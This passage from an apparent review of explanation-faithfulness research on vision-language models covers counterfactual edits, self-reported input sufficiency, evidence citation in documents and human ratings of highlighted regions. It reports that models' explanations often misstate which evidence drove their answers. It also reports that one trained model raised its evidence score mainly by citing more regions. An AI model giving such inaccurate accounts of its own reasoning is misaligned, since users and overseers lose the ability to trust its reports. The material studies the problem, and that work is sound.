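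The second test is easier than usual to set up because the model's explanation identifies what to change. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) edit the visual details that an explanation cites, check that the edits worked, and test whether the model's new answer and explanation fit the edited image. For the flooded street, the edit would replace the Italian sign with a Portuguese one. The explanation should then stop citing an Italian sign, and the verdict should change unless another clue, such as the number plates, still supports it. On questions about general knowledge, driving and the positions of objects, the models often gave responses that did not fit the edited image.

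### Quoting the decisive words

In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked four small open models, all now dated, to classify a text and then list the words that supported the answer. They compared these words with the words people had marked and with saliency scores. The models' agreement with people, measured by Cohen's κ, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English film reviews, and between 0.12 and 0.48 for signs of forced labour in news articles.

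Agreement was lowest, at 0.12 to 0.24, on checking claims about climate change against sentences from Wikipedia. Pairs of human annotators reached only 0.36 on this task, so the low scores are partly due to the task itself. For example, one claim was that the polar bear population has been growing, but it didn't specify a place or a period, so it is hard to tell which sentences are relevant.

For the film reviews and news articles, Brandl and Eberle also masked words and measured how far the models' preference for the right answer fell. They compared the words the models quoted, the words people marked, and the words that two gradient-based saliency methods scored highest. When they had masked 5% to 10% of the words, the preference fell most if those were words the models had quoted. The saliency methods often gave high scores to formatting, such as the marker for the start of a text, and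 lower scores to the article's content.

This comparison favours the quoted words, though. Neither the models nor the people had ranked their words, so Brandl and Eberle ranked them by how much masking them lowered the model's preference. The saliency methods relied on their own rankings. Masking the quoted words in random order had a smaller effect. The quotes evidently contained some words that mattered to the answer, but the models had not identified which ones mattered most.

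### Saying which input was enough

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested a simpler kind of statement. In one task, a model received a film's plot summary and poster and had to name the film's genres. In the same response, it had to state which genres it would have given from the plot alone and from the poster alone. The researchers then ran the model on each input separately to see which genres it actually gave.

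Their attribution rule counts an input as enough if the model's answer from that input alone matches its answer from both. The rule attributes the answer to one input if only that input is enough, to either if each is enough alone, and to both together if neither is. They apply the rule once to the answers the model predicts it would give and once to the answers it gives when run.

Suppose that a verifier checks the flooded-street claim using the photograph and Porto's weather records:

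| Evidence supplied | Answer the verifier says it would give | Answer when run |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and weather records | Refuted | Refuted |
| Photograph only | Refuted | Supported |
| Weather records only | Not enough information | Refuted |
| Attribution under the rule | Photograph | Weather records |

The verifier's statement credits the photograph, but in the separate runs only the weather records were enough.

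The study covered ten models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. These are the combined results for 300 films:

| Attribution | According to the models | According to the separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plot only | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Poster only | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Either was enough | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Both were needed | 14.3% | 38.0% |

The models overstated how often the plot was enough and understated how often they needed both inputs. Two answers had to list exactly the same genres to count as a match, which makes "both were needed" more common in the separate runs. When Javadov and colleagues allowed small differences, the gap for the open models narrowed but remained large.

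Two other tasks presented each mathematical problem both as text and as a picture, so either should have been enough. In the models' statements, either was enough for 92.6% of problems about whether a function is even or odd, and the separate runs were consistent with this for 80.9%. For problems about the maximum flow through a network, the figures were 88.3% and 54.6%. The models generally solved the problems better from text than from pictures, but their statements didn't reflect this.

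Javadov and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which a model has one input and predicts what it would answer with both. For the films, the models typically predicted a change for 9.6% of inputs, but supplying the missing plot or poster changed 70.1% of answers. Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and input, and none changed in the other two. The models also had to state whether the input they had was sufficient, and they typically called it insufficient for only 13.9% of the film answers that later changed. A verifier with this fault would often fail to warn a fact-checker that a photograph alone could not settle the claim.

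Some of these changes may have little to do with the new evidence, because the answers also changed with the prompt. The table gives medians for the eight open models. The last column shows how often the answer changed when the input stayed the same but the prompt also asked for an explanation.

| Task | Predicted change | Change after adding the missing input | Change after asking for an explanation |
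|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 8.8% | 60.6% | 59.8% |
| Even or odd functions | 0.0% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Maximum flow | 0.0% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| Driving scenes | 0.9% | 26.2% | 19.0% |

For film genres, asking for an explanation changed the answer about as often as adding the missing input did. The models' predictions about their own answers were still wrong, but this may be because the answers were unstable rather than because the models misjudged the evidence. Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. Adding an irrelevant poster would have been a useful control.

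The driving task is the only one with annotated evidence. Each question comes with views from six cameras around a car, and the dataset identifies the view that supports the answer. Javadov and colleagues split the cameras into two groups of three and treated each group as one input. Every model was more accurate with the group that contained the annotated view than with the other group, by a median of 27.9 percentage points.

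Across 504 cases, the models' statements singled out the group with the annotated view 56% of the time. The separate runs did so in only 30% of cases, mainly because either group was enough in 61% of them. The gap was extreme for GPT-5.6 Terra, whose statements singled out the annotated group for 65.4% of questions and whose separate runs did so for 15.4%. It answered 85.5% of questions correctly with one group and 90.9% with the other, so it seldom needed the annotated view.

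In this task, the models' statements matched the annotated evidence better than their behaviour did. One would expect this if a model states the evidence a person would cite, whether or not its own answer depends on it. The separate runs don't prove that the model ignored the annotated view when it had all six, because it could have used that view and still given the same answer without it. But if a statement credits only one group, the model should answer differently when given only the other group, and often it didn't.

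The match with the annotations is also less impressive than it looks, because the annotated view comes from the front camera in 38 of the 52 annotated questions. A program that always named the group that includes the front camera would be right at least 73% of the time, and only three of the ten models did better.

### Citing a region of a document

Ma and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDF documents averaging 41 pages. Each model had to answer and give the coordinates of a box around every supporting paragraph, table or figure. The correct boxes came from a program rather than annotators. It hid one piece of evidence at a time from a strong model and marked the piece as crucial if the model could no longer answer correctly. Ma and colleagues object to hand-drawn boxes partly because people draw them at different sizes. In an earlier document dataset, the average overlap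 (IoU) between annotators' boxes was only 0.50.

The last column below gives the share of responses with both a good answer and good evidence. Evidence counts as good if the boxes cover at least 60% of the crucial pieces, or if a grader model judges that the cited regions support the answer.

| Model | Answer quality, out of 100 | Crucial evidence found | Good answer and good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
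| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 31.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 7.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, the best open model | 72.3 | 11.3% | 22.5% |

Newer versions of several of these models may do better, but the first three gave answers of similar quality and differed greatly in how well they cited evidence. Imprecise box edges accounted for only 1% to 5% of failures, while 35% to 52% involved the wrong page or the wrong part of a page.

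A model might identify the right passage but be unable to convert its position into coordinates. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) tested this with six open models and 719 of the same questions. The models quoted their evidence word for word instead of giving coordinates. For a table or figure, they could quote a cell or the caption. One program divided the pages into blocks, such as paragraphs and tables, and another matched each quote to the most similar block.

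The models found at most 8.1% of the crucial evidence when they cited it by coordinates, but 25.9% to 46.9% when they quoted it. The share of correct answers with poor evidence fell from 82–97% to 39–65%. Answer quality hardly changed for five of the models and fell by 6.2 points for the sixth. Much of the models' apparent inability to cite evidence was therefore a problem with coordinates.

Some of the success also comes from the matching program. When Liu and colleagues searched for blocks using only the question, they found 23% to 29% of the crucial evidence. When they added the model's answer but left out its quotes, they found 33% to 43%, and for three of the six models this worked better than using the quotes. They take this as a sign that the answer also contains information about where the evidence is. But if a search program can find a convincing citation from the question and answer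 alone, a correct citation is weak evidence of what the model relied on.

The matching program also returns a block for every quote, so an invented quote still gets a real box. Quotes can identify only evidence that contains words, which matters more for photographs, where much of the evidence has none. A verifier could quote the Italian shop sign, but if it relied on the dark sky, it would have nothing to quote.

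Liu and colleagues then trained one model with a reward based on how well a grader thought the retrieved regions supported the answer. The share of crucial evidence the model found rose from 39.9% to 51.3%, but it also cited more than twice as many regions. When they limited it to the original number of citations, the gain disappeared. As with other training on visible explanations, the reward did not depend on whether the model needed the cited evidence.

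### Asking people to rate the region

Researchers can also show people the region a system highlights and ask how good it is. Roy, Leiter and Eger (2026) did this for VisExMEM, a system that scores how well a caption matches an image. VisExMEM splits the caption into small claims, and a separate object detector draws boxes around the evidence for each. A VLM then judges each claim using the boxes and the full image. It writes its explanation afterwards, so the explanation can't affect the score. Part of the training encourages the VLM to depend on the boxed evidence, by comparing the effect of hiding the box with the effect of hiding a random region of similar size.

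The human study used 300 image-text pairs, each with explanations from four systems. The raters did not know which system wrote each explanation. They first rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for qualities such as correctness and usefulness, without seeing any highlighted regions. VisExMEM's explanations averaged 4.75 for usefulness, close to the 4.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Once these ratings were locked, the raters saw up to three regions for each system that provided them. They then judged how accurately each region located the evidence and whether it was enough to decide the claim.

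The order matters because a region can make an explanation look better than it is. "The location is wrong" is a vague explanation of the flooded-street verdict, but it seems clearer next to a box around the Italian sign. Locking the first ratings prevents this. But the raters had already read an explanation when they judged the regions, and a persuasive one might have made them rate the regions more generously.

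Three raters judged the same 30 pairs, and their agreement on the regions had an average weighted κ of 0.58:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters' scores / average squared difference expected by chance)

A two-point disagreement therefore counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The raters were within one point of each other 86.9% of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds because most ratings were near the top of the scale. The 0.58 measures how much people agreed with one another about regions they were shown, not how well the system's regions matched regions that people chose for themselves.

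Judging a proposed region is easier than finding the evidence, and it can give a different result. In the version of the flooded street with Italian number plates, suppose that one annotator has independently boxed the sign. A rater then sees one of these regions:

| Region shown | Is it enough to decide the claim? | IoU with the annotator's box |
|---|---|---|
| Shop sign | Yes | 1.00 |
| Number plate | Yes | 0.00 |
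| Whole photograph | Yes | 0.06 |

Raters can rightly approve a box around the number plate, even though its overlap score is zero. But a box around the whole photograph also passes, as it does on sufficiency scores. A separate accuracy rating, like the one in this study, may reveal that problem. Raters may also approve a reasonable box without noticing better evidence elsewhere. A study could measure both overlap and approval by asking people to mark the evidence themselves before showing them the system's box.

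Ratings, like overlap scores, measure only plausibility, so they would not reveal a verifier that relies on the sky.
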